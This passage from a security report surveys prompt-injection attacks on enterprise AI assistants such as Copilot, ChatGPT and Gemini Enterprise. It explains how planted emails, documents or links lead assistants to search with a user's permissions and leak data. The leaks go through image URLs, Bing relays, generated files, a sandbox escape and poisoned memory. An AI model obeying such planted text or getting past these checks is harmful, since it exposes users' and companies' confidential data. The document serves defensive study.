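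Radware reports that this version worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI reports a 50% success rate for what appears to be the same attack. The "restructuring materials" email and user request that OpenAI published have the same wording as those in Radware's report, although OpenAI does not name the researchers. Neither company gives the number of trials. Radware had several variants of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one a day after its first report, so the two figures may describe different variants.

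The victim's company could not block the request because it came from OpenAI's servers. Browsers enforce content security policies, and no browser was involved. A company's web gateway inspects only traffic that passes through the company's network. Radware also found no restriction like url_safe on where the agent could send requests, so the attacker could use any server, not just a trusted host.

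Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. OpenAI has since extended its address check, Safe Url, to Deep Research's searches and page visits.

### How a planted request passes as part of the task

The three attacks differed in how they made an unwanted action look like something the user wanted. AgentFlayer's text contradicted the user's request for a summary, so it had to read as if the user had changed their mind. This resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The text also told ChatGPT to drop the summary and give only a short answer, so a victim might have noticed that the summary was missing.

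GeminiJack's text added another search to the employee's task without interrupting it. The employee had asked a question about company documents, so the assistant was already supposed to be searching them. Because the answer arrived as usual, the employee had little reason to look further.

ShadowLeak's email matched the user's task most closely. The user had told the agent to "check every source which could supply information" about a new employee. The attacker's lookup page appeared to be such a source, and the email warned that the report would be deficient without it, so an agent trying to be thorough had a reason to open the page.

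Radware concluded that it was "relatively easy" to persuade the model that the task was legitimate, and that the hard part was getting it to carry out a suspicious action. The refusals in Radware's early attempts don't quite fit this conclusion, but the later failures support it. By then the agent was trying to open the page, and something was stopping the request or leaving out the data.

Plausible requests are also difficult to filter. OpenAI writes that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false stories, and that filters placed in front of an agent don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. It compares the problem to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. To judge the restructuring email, a filter would need information about whether the company really uses that lookup service and whether the sender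 has a legitimate reason to ask for it, which a new HR employee might also lack.

### Why the user's permissions set the size of the loss

The agent searches with the user's access, so an attacker can use the same document against different employees, and the losses can vary greatly depending on whose agent reads it. A warehouse worker's agent might find shift rotas and safety manuals, while the finance director's could find bank details, salary reviews and plans for an acquisition.

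Brodt and colleagues argue that the severity of an attack depends on the compromised application's permissions, connections and tools. OpenAI makes a similar point about its browser agent, which can take many of the actions a user can, so a successful attack could in principle be just as broad. A company that uses Gemini Enterprise decides in advance which data sources the assistant may search. According to Noma's researchers, the assistant then has persistent access to those sources for every user's queries, so an attack on one department could reach a source that another department needed.

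A search may return only a few files, and an image address can hold only a limited amount of text, but an attacker can try to get round both limits by asking for more searches or spreading the data over several requests. Permissions are a firmer limit because the file store won't open a document that the user has no right to see, however the planted instructions are worded. Reducing permissions therefore limits the damage even when the model obeys every planted instruction.

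The demonstrations took much less data than the permissions allowed. Zenity's researchers stole API keys that they had placed in a test account, and Radware's took one invented employee's name and address. Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but it expects the same method to work through Google Drive, SharePoint, Teams and other connectors, and to reach contracts, meeting notes and customer records. Noma's lengthy emails are the best evidence that larger thefts were practical.

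The table sets the three attacks beside EchoLeak, where the planted text did not direct a search.

| Attack | Entry | Tool the planted text used | Data within reach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | An email that Copilot retrieved for an ordinary question | None | Whatever was already in the context window | Image address, through a Microsoft Teams service |
| AgentFlayer (ChatGPT) | A document that the user uploaded, or possibly one shared with them | File search in the connected Google Drive | The user's Drive; the test took API keys | Image address on a trusted hosting service |
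| GeminiJack (Gemini Enterprise) | A shared document, invitation or email that an employee's search retrieved | Search across the connected company sources | Emails, calendars and documents; the tests took lengthy emails | Image address on the attacker's own server |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT Deep Research) | An email that the agent read during a research task | Web browsing, after reading the mailbox | The user's mailbox; the test took a name and address | Web request from OpenAI's servers |

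## Why did closing one way out not stop the attacks?

When EchoLeak became public in June 2025, Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw and was adding further layers of defence. By the end of 2026, researchers at two security companies had demonstrated four more ways to steal company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. In each case, Copilot still followed an outsider's instructions and used the employee's permissions to find the data. The attacks differed most in the last step, where the researchers kept finding new ways to get the data out.

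### SearchLeak: a link instead of a document

*SearchLeak*, by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis published it on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The attacker sends an employee a link by email, Teams or any other channel. The link opens Microsoft's real search page, so the address wouldn't trigger a filter that looks for suspicious websites.

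The page could take a search query from its own address, as many search pages do, but Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms. The attacker's link contained instructions to search the employee's mailbox, take the title of an email and put it into the address of an image. Copilot followed them as soon as the employee clicked the link. Varonis calls the technique "parameter-to-prompt injection".

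The text in this link reached Copilot as the employee's question. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents can't help when the surrounding software presents an attacker's words as the user's. With text planted in an invoice, the model has at least some chance of treating it as untrusted, because it arrives as part of a document.

Microsoft had a safeguard against images in Copilot's answers. It wrapped the output in a code block, which makes the browser show the contents as plain text and not load any images. But it did this only after Copilot had finished its answer, and the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image when the safeguard took effect. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. This safeguard would have worked if it had acted sooner,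 whereas the filter in EchoLeak had failed to recognise one way of writing a link.

The request also had to satisfy the page's content security policy, which blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from any address under bing.com, Microsoft's search engine. People can search Bing with a picture by giving the picture's address, and Bing then fetches the picture. The browser sent Bing an address that was on the attacker's server and contained the email's title. When Bing tried to fetch the picture, the title appeared in the attacker's log.

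Varonis demonstrated the theft of one email's subject line. Subject lines often contain one-time login codes, and these often remain valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Copilot could also search meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans if the employee had access to them.

### The disagreement over SearchLeak's severity

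Microsoft's public record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists it as "Critical" under Microsoft's own rating system. But its score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula, is 6.5 out of 10, which is only medium.

Sources also disagree about the flaw's severity score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it judged that an attack needed no action by the victim. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) attributes the same score to the database. But The Next Web checked the database's entry and found a score of 6.5, with the same components as Microsoft's score. The database may have changed its entry between these reports.

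The whole difference comes from the click. In version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw that exposes confidential data over the internet but doesn't alter or destroy anything gets 3.60 points for its impact. It gets another 2.84 points for ease of attack if the victim has to do something, or 3.89 if not. CVSS rounds up to the next tenth:

3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, which becomes 6.5

3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which becomes 7.5

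Varonis's attack needed a click, so 6.5 is the better score for the attack as demonstrated. But the click was needed only to get the instructions in, not to send the data out through Bing. Later that year, other researchers combined a similar Bing route with an email that nobody had to open. A medium score for a whole attack can therefore hide a component that would be just as useful in a more serious one.

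### Why one helpful service can defeat an allowed list

A content security policy has no control over what the sites on its list do next. Let A be the set of sites on the list, and let F(a) be the set of sites that a listed site a will contact on request. The data can then reach any site in

A ∪ F(a₁) ∪ F(a₂) ∪ …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the listed sites. If just one of them will fetch any address on the web, this set is the whole web. The other entries may be perfectly safe, but an attacker who knows about that one service can ignore them.

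Security engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request the outsider chooses. Varonis notes that it has been familiar for more than a decade. The usual worry is that the server can reach private systems inside a company's network. In these attacks, the server was useful because it could reach the outside world when the browser couldn't.

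The services worked as Microsoft designed them. EchoLeak used a Teams service that fetches previews, as Reddy and Gujral explain. Bing fetched a picture because picture search requires one. Office software fetches addresses for many reasons, so a policy that trusts a large part of a software company's network will probably include more than one service that can act as a relay.

Varonis recommends checking lists of allowed sites for any that fetch addresses supplied by users. Companies can do this for their own web applications, but they can't change the policy on Copilot's page because Microsoft writes it.

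An entry on the list can also become unsafe when its owner changes. In September 2025, Noma Security, which later published GeminiJack, disclosed an attack called ForcedLeak on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents that work with customer records. The attacker put instructions into a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent collected customer data and put it into an image address.

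Salesforce's content security policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for $5. The browser then sent the data straight to their site, without a relay. The policy identified the domain by name, so the browser couldn't detect the change of owner. Salesforce took back control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. That list also needs regular checks, since any domain on it could expire.

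### ReLeak: one email, three ways out

The researchers who found EchoLeak returned to Copilot in 2026. By then they worked at Cato AI Labs, because the network security company Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, all of which Microsoft had already fixed.

Each attack starts as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot reads while working on an employee's ordinary request. According to Infosecurity Magazine, instructions planted in the email could then make Copilot retrieve confidential information and send it out without asking the employee for approval. EchoLeak's instructions, by contrast, had only told the model to choose from what was already in its context window.

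Copilot refused the researchers' direct instruction but followed a version "presented as a routine business requirement", according to Cato's report as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. The researchers made the malicious request look like a necessary part of the employee's task, much as Radware did with its fake employee lookup page in ShadowLeak. Microsoft's protections against indirect prompt injection didn't stop this version. An attacker whose request is refused can keep rewording it until one version works.

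With Copilot now following their instructions, the researchers got data out in three ways.

| Way out | What contacted the attacker's server | Identifier | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| A link in a file that Copilot created | Microsoft's background services | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Code that Copilot ran | The code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

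#### The image

Copilot put the confidential information into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the information to the attacker's server. SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*). TechRadar names Teams, the relay used in EchoLeak, but Infosecurity Magazine, Antipov and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* name Bing.

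Microsoft had described SearchLeak as "fully mitigated" on 4 June, yet between 29 July and 20 August Cato reported the three flaws it had found. SearchLeak needed every step of the attack to work, so Microsoft may have stopped it by changing how the search page handled queries, or by wrapping the output earlier, without changing Bing. Microsoft doesn't specify the change in its record, which classifies the flaw as command injection. That term describes how the instructions got in, not how the data got out. Microsoft may also have closed the route Varonis had used, and Cato then found another one through Bing.

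If the first explanation is right, the fix stopped SearchLeak but left a way to send data out that the next attacker who got in could use. An engineer who receives a report of an attack that combines several flaws therefore has good reason to fix all of them, even though fixing one is enough to make the demonstration fail.

#### The generated file

The second attack used Copilot's ability to create documents. The planted text made Copilot create a file containing a link, with the confidential information in the link's address. The file then went into OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's services for storing and sharing files. Microsoft's background services opened the link when they processed the file. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

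Antipov reports that in tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, so closing the chat would not have stopped the leak. This happened even if the employee never opened the file. As in ShadowLeak, the request came from the vendor's servers, so the browser's policy could not block it and the victim company's network monitoring could not detect it.

The background services acted as a relay, as Bing had, but the browser never needed permission to contact them. Someone could have checked every site on the browser's allowed list and still missed this route. To find it, they would have had to trace what happens to a file after Copilot creates it, including in software that another team may have written for a different purpose.

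#### The code sandbox

Copilot can also write and run Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent it from causing harm elsewhere. Microsoft says in its documentation that each session gets a new virtual machine, a simulated computer that the system destroys afterwards. It also says these machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic", which prevents the code from sending data to external servers.

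Cato's researchers found ways around the network restrictions and sent confidential information directly to an outside server, without needing Bing or any other relay. Destroying the machine afterwards couldn't help, because the data had already left.

Microsoft's documentation describes another safeguard, which scans running code for malicious patterns and ends the session if it finds suspicious activity, such as attempts to open restricted files or gain extra privileges. A program that sends text to a web server might do neither. Ordinary programs routinely send text to web servers, so doing so is clearly suspicious only where no network traffic should be possible.

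This flaw has a severity score of 8.6 (high), raised from an initial 7.4. The other two flaws had no public scores when Cato published its report because their public records were still empty. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use Copilot's code interpreter, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected them. In August 2026, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) had already described a different attack in which a malicious document led to an escape from Copilot's sandbox.

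### Why defenders have the harder job at the exit

Each of the three ReLeak attacks worked without the others. Cato's researchers say an attacker could combine them, though they did not demonstrate all three together. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, but the file route stayed open until 11 November and the Bing route until 15 November. For about eight weeks after the sandbox fix, an attacker could have used either of the other routes with the same kind of email.

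An attacker needs one open exit, while the defender has to close them all. Imagine an assistant with 20 possible exits, and engineers who have a 95% chance of securing each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are secure is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so there is a 64% chance that at least one is open. The numbers are only an illustration, and real mistakes aren't independent, since one wrong assumption can leave several exits open. But adding a feature that creates another exit makes the defender's job harder even if the engineers are as careful as before.

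Zenity Labs expected this in 2025. Its researchers wrote that attackers could still steal data through images, more than two years after Johann Rehberger first uncovered the technique, but no longer had to rely on it. Agents now had built-in tools that made it easier to collect data and send it out. As the researchers predicted, two of the three ReLeak attacks used such tools, one to create files and the other to run code.

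AI has also made the search for weaknesses easier. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote malicious prompts, tested them on Copilot, studied its refusals and adjusted the next attempt. For EchoLeak, the same team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, according to Fortune. We can't tell from this how much time the agents saved, but a person no longer has to write every attempt.

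An AI agent's refusals can help whoever is testing it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, another set of Copilot flaws found by Varonis. When Copilot declined a request, it explained why, and Varonis's researchers used the explanations to work out how its safeguards operated, without looking for errors in the code. An attacker with AI agents could run many such conversations at once. Microsoft can do the same before it releases a feature, with the advantage of knowing how its services are connected.

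### Has Microsoft made too little progress?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits when customers think the built-in protection is inadequate. But the attacks did work, and Microsoft fixed the flaws they used.

Some evidence favors Microsoft. It took about five months to fix EchoLeak, but it fixed the ReLeak sandbox flaw within four to seven weeks and the other two within 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when between 29 July and 20 August Cato reported each one. Cato knew of no affected customers. Microsoft also publishes records of flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. It gave transparency as its only reason for publishing the SearchLeak record, and on 7 May 2026 it had published a record of another information-disclosure flaw in Copilot under the same title.

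Some repairs were slow. Varonis reported Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025, and news of its patch came only in August 2026. Both attacks began with a link. Reprompt's link contained instructions, and Varonis was surprised that the same trick later worked on Enterprise Search, which was supposed to have stronger protections.

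The speed of these repairs is a fair measure of how Microsoft responds to reports, but Cato's complaint is about whether the next malicious email will work. The repeated use of Bing and the success of a lightly disguised instruction both support that complaint.

Microsoft's July 2025 account distinguishes between probabilistic and deterministic defences, which helps in judging which failures matter most. The classifier is probabilistic, and Microsoft had never promised that it would catch everything, so its failure to catch the disguised business requirement was disappointing but not surprising.

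The sandbox failure is harder to excuse. Microsoft's documentation stated without qualification that no traffic could leave, so a customer could reasonably have relied on the sandbox to prevent leaks even if the model was deceived. The browser's policy worked as designed, but Microsoft already knew from EchoLeak that it could be bypassed through Teams. Reviewing every listed service that fetches addresses might then have revealed the problem with Bing before Varonis found it.

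A review of that kind would still have missed the background file services, which were not on the browser's route. Vendors can reduce this problem by tracing where data could go before they give an assistant a new ability. They can also use designs that check whether an action is allowed to use confidential data, so that protection doesn't depend on someone having thought of every way data could leave.

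## Can a single document give an attacker lasting control?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker wrote all the instructions in advance. EchoLeak's email could work again whenever Copilot retrieved it, but its text stayed the same. To change the instructions, the attacker had to get another message to the assistant.

In 2026, researchers published attacks that gave the attacker more lasting control. In some, the assistant kept receiving new instructions during the attack. In others, the planted text made the assistant save an instruction that it would reread in every later conversation. Ending the session stops an attack that depends on it, but doesn't remove a saved instruction.

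### ChatMate: typing into someone else's assistant

On 30 July 2026, Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of the data security company Rubrik, published ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It starts with a Word document that looks like routine business but contains hidden text. In the demonstration, an employee uploads the document and asks Copilot to fill in some details. The hidden text gets Copilot to run the attacker's code in its sandbox.

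The sandbox had no internet connection. Fiehler (2026) explains in *Phantom Keystrokes* that the code took control of the sandbox and used a flaw in the surrounding cloud infrastructure to break out onto the underlying server, which was connected to the internet.

At first, Lahav used this connection only to copy out documents that users had given Copilot to process. He found the result underwhelming because most of a company's mail and files never pass through the sandbox. About a week later, he realised the connection could also carry text the other way.

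The attacker could use the hidden text to tell Copilot to treat the program's output as instructions and to pass its answers back to the program. The attacker would then type a request, which would reach Copilot as program output. Copilot would carry it out with the employee's permissions and return the answer through the program. The employee would not have to do anything after the upload.

Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution", after remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. An attacker who writes all the instructions in advance has to guess what is worth stealing and how to word the request. With ChatMate, an attacker could ask what the employee was working on, read the answer and then ask for a particular file. If Copilot refused, the attacker could try another wording straight away.

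Joe Hladik, the head of Rubrik Zero Labs, said in a Rubrik-sponsored interview that the escape gave "basically free access" to files in SharePoint and OneDrive (SiliconANGLE, *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security*, 2026). According to Lahav's more precise account, the researchers could not reach other customers' data from the server, and they got the victim's files by asking Copilot for them. The employee's permissions therefore still limited the loss.

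Lahav writes that the attacker's control lasts until the attacker stops or the conversation reaches its maximum number of turns, although Callahan (2026), in *Remote Prompt Execution Is a New Vulnerability Class*, calls the channel "persistent". Lahav had to simulate the internet connection to the attacker in his recorded demonstration because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, but he says the rest was real.

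### When did Microsoft fix it?

Callahan dates the patch to Microsoft's June 2026 security update. But Lahav says that he reported the flaws on 10 February, and that Microsoft fixed the one inside the sandbox on 19 March and the one that allowed the escape in mid-April.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) helps explain the difference. Microsoft published this advisory on 9 June for customers of Azure Kubernetes Service, which companies use to run their own software on Microsoft's cloud. The service contained the same faulty component, and customers had to install an update themselves. Microsoft probably closed the route from Copilot in April and told these customers what to install in June.

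The advisory doesn't mention Copilot. Its severity score of 8.8 out of 10 covers breaking out onto the server, but not how much company data an attacker could then have obtained through the assistant. Microsoft recorded no exploitation of the flaw and paid Lahav a $48,000 reward.

### Reprompt: new orders from a web server

Lahav presents ChatMate as the first publicly documented case of its kind, but acknowledges that Reprompt, an earlier attack that Varonis disclosed in January 2026, used a closely related method. Reprompt didn't need to escape from a sandbox because the consumer version of Copilot could already open web pages.

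Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that starts when the victim clicks a link to Copilot's real website. The link contains an instruction that sends Copilot to the attacker's server, where it finds another instruction. To follow that one, Copilot has to open a new address that includes some information about the user, and the server replies with a further instruction. In this way, the attacker requests details such as the user's name, location and last conversation, one after another.

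Copilot had a safeguard that could remove sensitive data from a web request, but it applied only to the first request, so later ones went out unaltered. The exchange also continued after the victim closed the chat because the login session was still valid.

The server could choose each question based on the previous answers. If an answer showed that the victim worked in a particular industry, for example, the server could request more sensitive information. This also made the theft harder to investigate, since the later requests did not appear in the original link.

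### Writing to the assistant's memory

Many assistants have a memory feature, which saves notes about the user and adds them to the context window in later conversations. For example, it might save that the user works in accounts and prefers short answers. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to save an instruction among these notes. The instruction is then added to the context window in each later conversation, although the model hasn't changed.

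ZombieAgent, an attack that Radware disclosed in January 2026, used a single file to gain lasting control of ChatGPT. When the user shared the file, hidden instructions in it added two rules to ChatGPT's memory. The first was to look for a certain email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second was to save any sensitive information that the user shared.

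OpenAI had tried to keep memory and outside services apart by blocking ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connector there. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read the poisoned memory first and then open the mailbox. The researchers also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without leaking any data. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025.

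The set of flaws that Varonis found and named CoSnitch includes a similar weakness in the consumer version of Copilot. When a user asked for a summary of a malicious web page, Copilot produced a normal-looking summary but also saved the attacker's text to memory. In one example, the attacker used that text to tell Copilot that a known software flaw posed no risk.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the saved text survived the usual responses to a break-in, including changing the password, ending all login sessions and re-enrolling the device. These steps lock out someone who has stolen a password, but this attack didn't require one. Varonis calls the saved text permanent, though users could delete it if they thought to check Copilot's memory settings.

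An attacker can also use an agent's memory to control it remotely. In October 2024, Johann Rehberger demonstrated ZombAI, an attack in which a malicious web page put an instruction into ChatGPT's memory to keep checking a GitHub page for new orders. He could then change what ChatGPT did by editing that page.

### Which of these attacks affected workplace products?

| Attack | Product | What the victim did | How long control could last |
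|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot, for companies | Uploaded a document | Until the attacker stopped or the conversation reached its turn limit |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal, for consumers | Clicked a link | During the login session, even with the chat closed |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT, plan not specified | Shared a file | Across chats, while the rules stayed in memory |
| CoSnitch (memory flaw) | Copilot Personal, for consumers | Asked for a summary of a web page | Across chats, until the user deleted the saved text |

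Brodt and colleagues list Reprompt among attacks on enterprise tools, but Varonis says Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. CoSnitch also appears to have been limited to the consumer version of Copilot, according to *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* (Blake, 2026). The United Nations University also treats CoSnitch as a consumer flaw, with a severity score of 8.8.

A flaw in a consumer assistant can still expose company data. Copilot Personal can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and in Varonis's tests it retrieved a password from the body of an email. An employee who connects a work account to a personal assistant gives the assistant access to company data, possibly without the IT department knowing.

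ZombieAgent is harder to classify because Radware does not say which ChatGPT subscriptions it tested. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* notes that companies use ChatGPT widely, and its connectors link to workplace services such as Teams and Outlook. But Radware demonstrated the attack mainly with Gmail.

### The seven stages of "promptware"

Brodt and colleagues think "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for attacks like these. They propose "promptware", meaning malicious software in the form of prompts. To describe how it works, they adapt the kill chain, a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. A kill chain divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can look for ways to interrupt each one.

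The table applies their seven stages to the invoice attack on the accounts clerk.

| Stage | Meaning | In the invoice attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context window | The clerk's request brings in the invoice |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse | The request to send bank details passes for part of the job |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out which data and tools it can reach | Absent, since the attacker assumes that the assistant can search files |
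| Persistence | The text remains available for later use | The invoice stays in the mailbox, where another search may find it |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | Absent |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, applications or devices | Absent |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The assistant finds the contracts and bank details and sends them out |

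Brodt and colleagues divide persistence into two kinds. The invoice has the weaker kind, because it can affect the assistant again only if a later question leads the assistant to retrieve it. Text saved in the assistant's memory has the stronger kind, because the model reads it whatever the user asks. They write that memory "guarantees" reactivation, but the model may still refuse to follow the text.

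The missing stages would make the invoice attack worse. If the hidden text included an instruction to forward the invoice to the clerk's colleagues, their assistants might read it too. Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack in March 2024 with Morris II, an email that made an assistant copy the malicious text into its replies.

Lateral movement can also mean reaching another application on the same device. In a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, a planted calendar invitation made the assistant wait until the user thanked it, then open a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

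### How many attacks go through several stages?

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In the abstract of the current version, they report that at least 21 attacks went through four or more stages, and their table of incidents lists 22. The introduction gives a lower figure, at least 15, because it counts only attacks from 2025 and January 2026.

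| Period | Cases reviewed | Four or more stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

No attack went through more than five stages. Most of the increase in stages came between 2023, when the review had only three cases, and 2024, although Brodt and colleagues describe the increase as steady. After 2024, the share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% to 71%, and the share with five rose from 25% to 29%. The review covers prominent cases, so it can't show how common such attacks are.

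The total depends on a generous definition of persistence. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack partly because its email stayed in the victim's mailbox. If text that merely stays in a mailbox or shared document didn't count as persistent, EchoLeak, GeminiJack, ForcedLeak and two others would drop to three stages, and the total would be 17.

EchoLeak's privilege escalation is debatable too. Brodt and colleagues define this stage as jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety training or other restrictions. For EchoLeak, their table lists Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved texts as this stage, but that mixing is a normal part of how the product works.

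### Is it useful to think of planted text as malware?

The comparison with malware is most useful after an attack. Someone dealing with malware has to find out whether it installed anything, whether it still receives commands and where else it has spread, and the same questions apply to an AI assistant. Deleting ZombieAgent's original file would not have removed the rules from ChatGPT's memory, and closing the chat would not have stopped Reprompt.

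Brodt and colleagues argue in an essay for Lawfare that defenders should assume planted text will get in and deceive the model, and concentrate on stopping what comes next. Their review found that research on defences had neglected the later stages of an attack. It lists three kinds of defence against command and control and none against reconnaissance.

Planted text is less reliable than malware, because a computer executes code whether or not its instructions make sense, while a model may follow the same text on one attempt and not on the next. The Lawfare essay compares these attacks to campaigns such as Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and NotPetya, which spread through companies around the world. Nothing in the review approaches that scale, and the essay says that both of its worked examples lacked reconnaissance and command and control.

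Attackers also often skip stages. Only one of the 36 cases included reconnaissance, and two included command and control through prompts. Brodt and colleagues say the model is not "a rigid taxonomy" and that attackers may omit or merge stages. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further and advises against forcing attacks into a sequence, because one part of an attack can serve several stages.

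The order of the stages can also vary. Brodt and colleagues put reconnaissance after the planted text has entered the assistant, but Radware's researchers asked ChatGPT about its tools before they wrote the successful ShadowLeak email. *ChainWatch* (2026), a proposal for detecting attacks on agents that use outside tools, puts reconnaissance first. It also makes exfiltration a separate stage, whereas Brodt and colleagues combine searching for the data and sending it out in their last stage. Separating them suits data theft better because the two steps need different defences.

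The boundary between the first two stages is also unclear. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its aim, getting past the model's safety training, and a prompt injection by its method, overriding trusted instructions with untrusted text, so an attack can be either or both. A request to search the company's files may not need a jailbreak, because searching files is the assistant's job. *SoK* also treats memory poisoning as a new channel for familiar kinds of planted text, so the text that gets into memory may be worded just like an ordinary malicious email.

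ZombieAgent shows why a defender shouldn't rely too heavily on the stage labels. Brodt and colleagues record no command and control for it because they define that stage as fetching instructions from the internet. But ZombieAgent's rule made ChatGPT check the user's mailbox for the attacker's email at every message, so the attacker could presumably change ChatGPT's instructions by sending a new email. Blocking the assistant from opening unknown websites would not have prevented this.

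## How often do these attacks succeed, and have criminals used them?

Radware reported a success rate of 100%, and OpenAI reported 50%, for what appears to be the same ShadowLeak attack. To compare such figures, we need to know what the testers counted as a success and how many attempts the attacker had.

### What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) count an attempt as successful only if the planted text affected the agent's behaviour and the agent then did what the attacker wanted. The first condition excludes the agent's ordinary mistakes. Where the goal leaves a trace, such as a sent email or a changed security setting, they also check for that trace.

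Most benchmarks make sure that the agent reads the planted text, so they measure only part of the chain. The chance that one email leads to a theft is

P(delivered) × P(read) × P(obeyed) × P(found) × P(sent)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked. With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.018, or 1.8%. In this example, the model obeys one planted instruction in ten, but fewer than one email in fifty leads to a theft.

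However, the attacker can send more than one email, and repetition raises the chance of at least one success, as it does with the chunks of the EchoLeak email. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real repeated attempts are rarely independent of one another. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's safety tests. When the model operated a computer without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Some attacks or tasks must have been much harder than others, so repeating them helped less. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

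Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent always falls for an attack during one task in five and never during the others. The attack succeeds on 20% of tasks, whether it is tried once or 200 times on each. But an attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable can succeed every time, and can reuse the attack on other companies that have the same agent.

### Why attackers who adapt do better

Many benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks that researchers wrote before choosing the model to test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how the target responds and changes the next attempt. Radware's researchers did this by hand, rewriting the ShadowLeak email after each failure.

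OpenAI has automated prompt injection testing with a model called GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for causing a valid failure and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack.

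GPT-Red found successful indirect attacks on GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers did. OpenAI also tried it on a vending machine run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a $100 item for the same price and cancel another customer's order.

An automated attacker may have advantages that a criminal lacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes one that OpenAI built to test the agent in its Atlas browser. This attacker could try each attack in a simulator and get back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, while an outsider usually sees much less.

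### Tests with emails and documents

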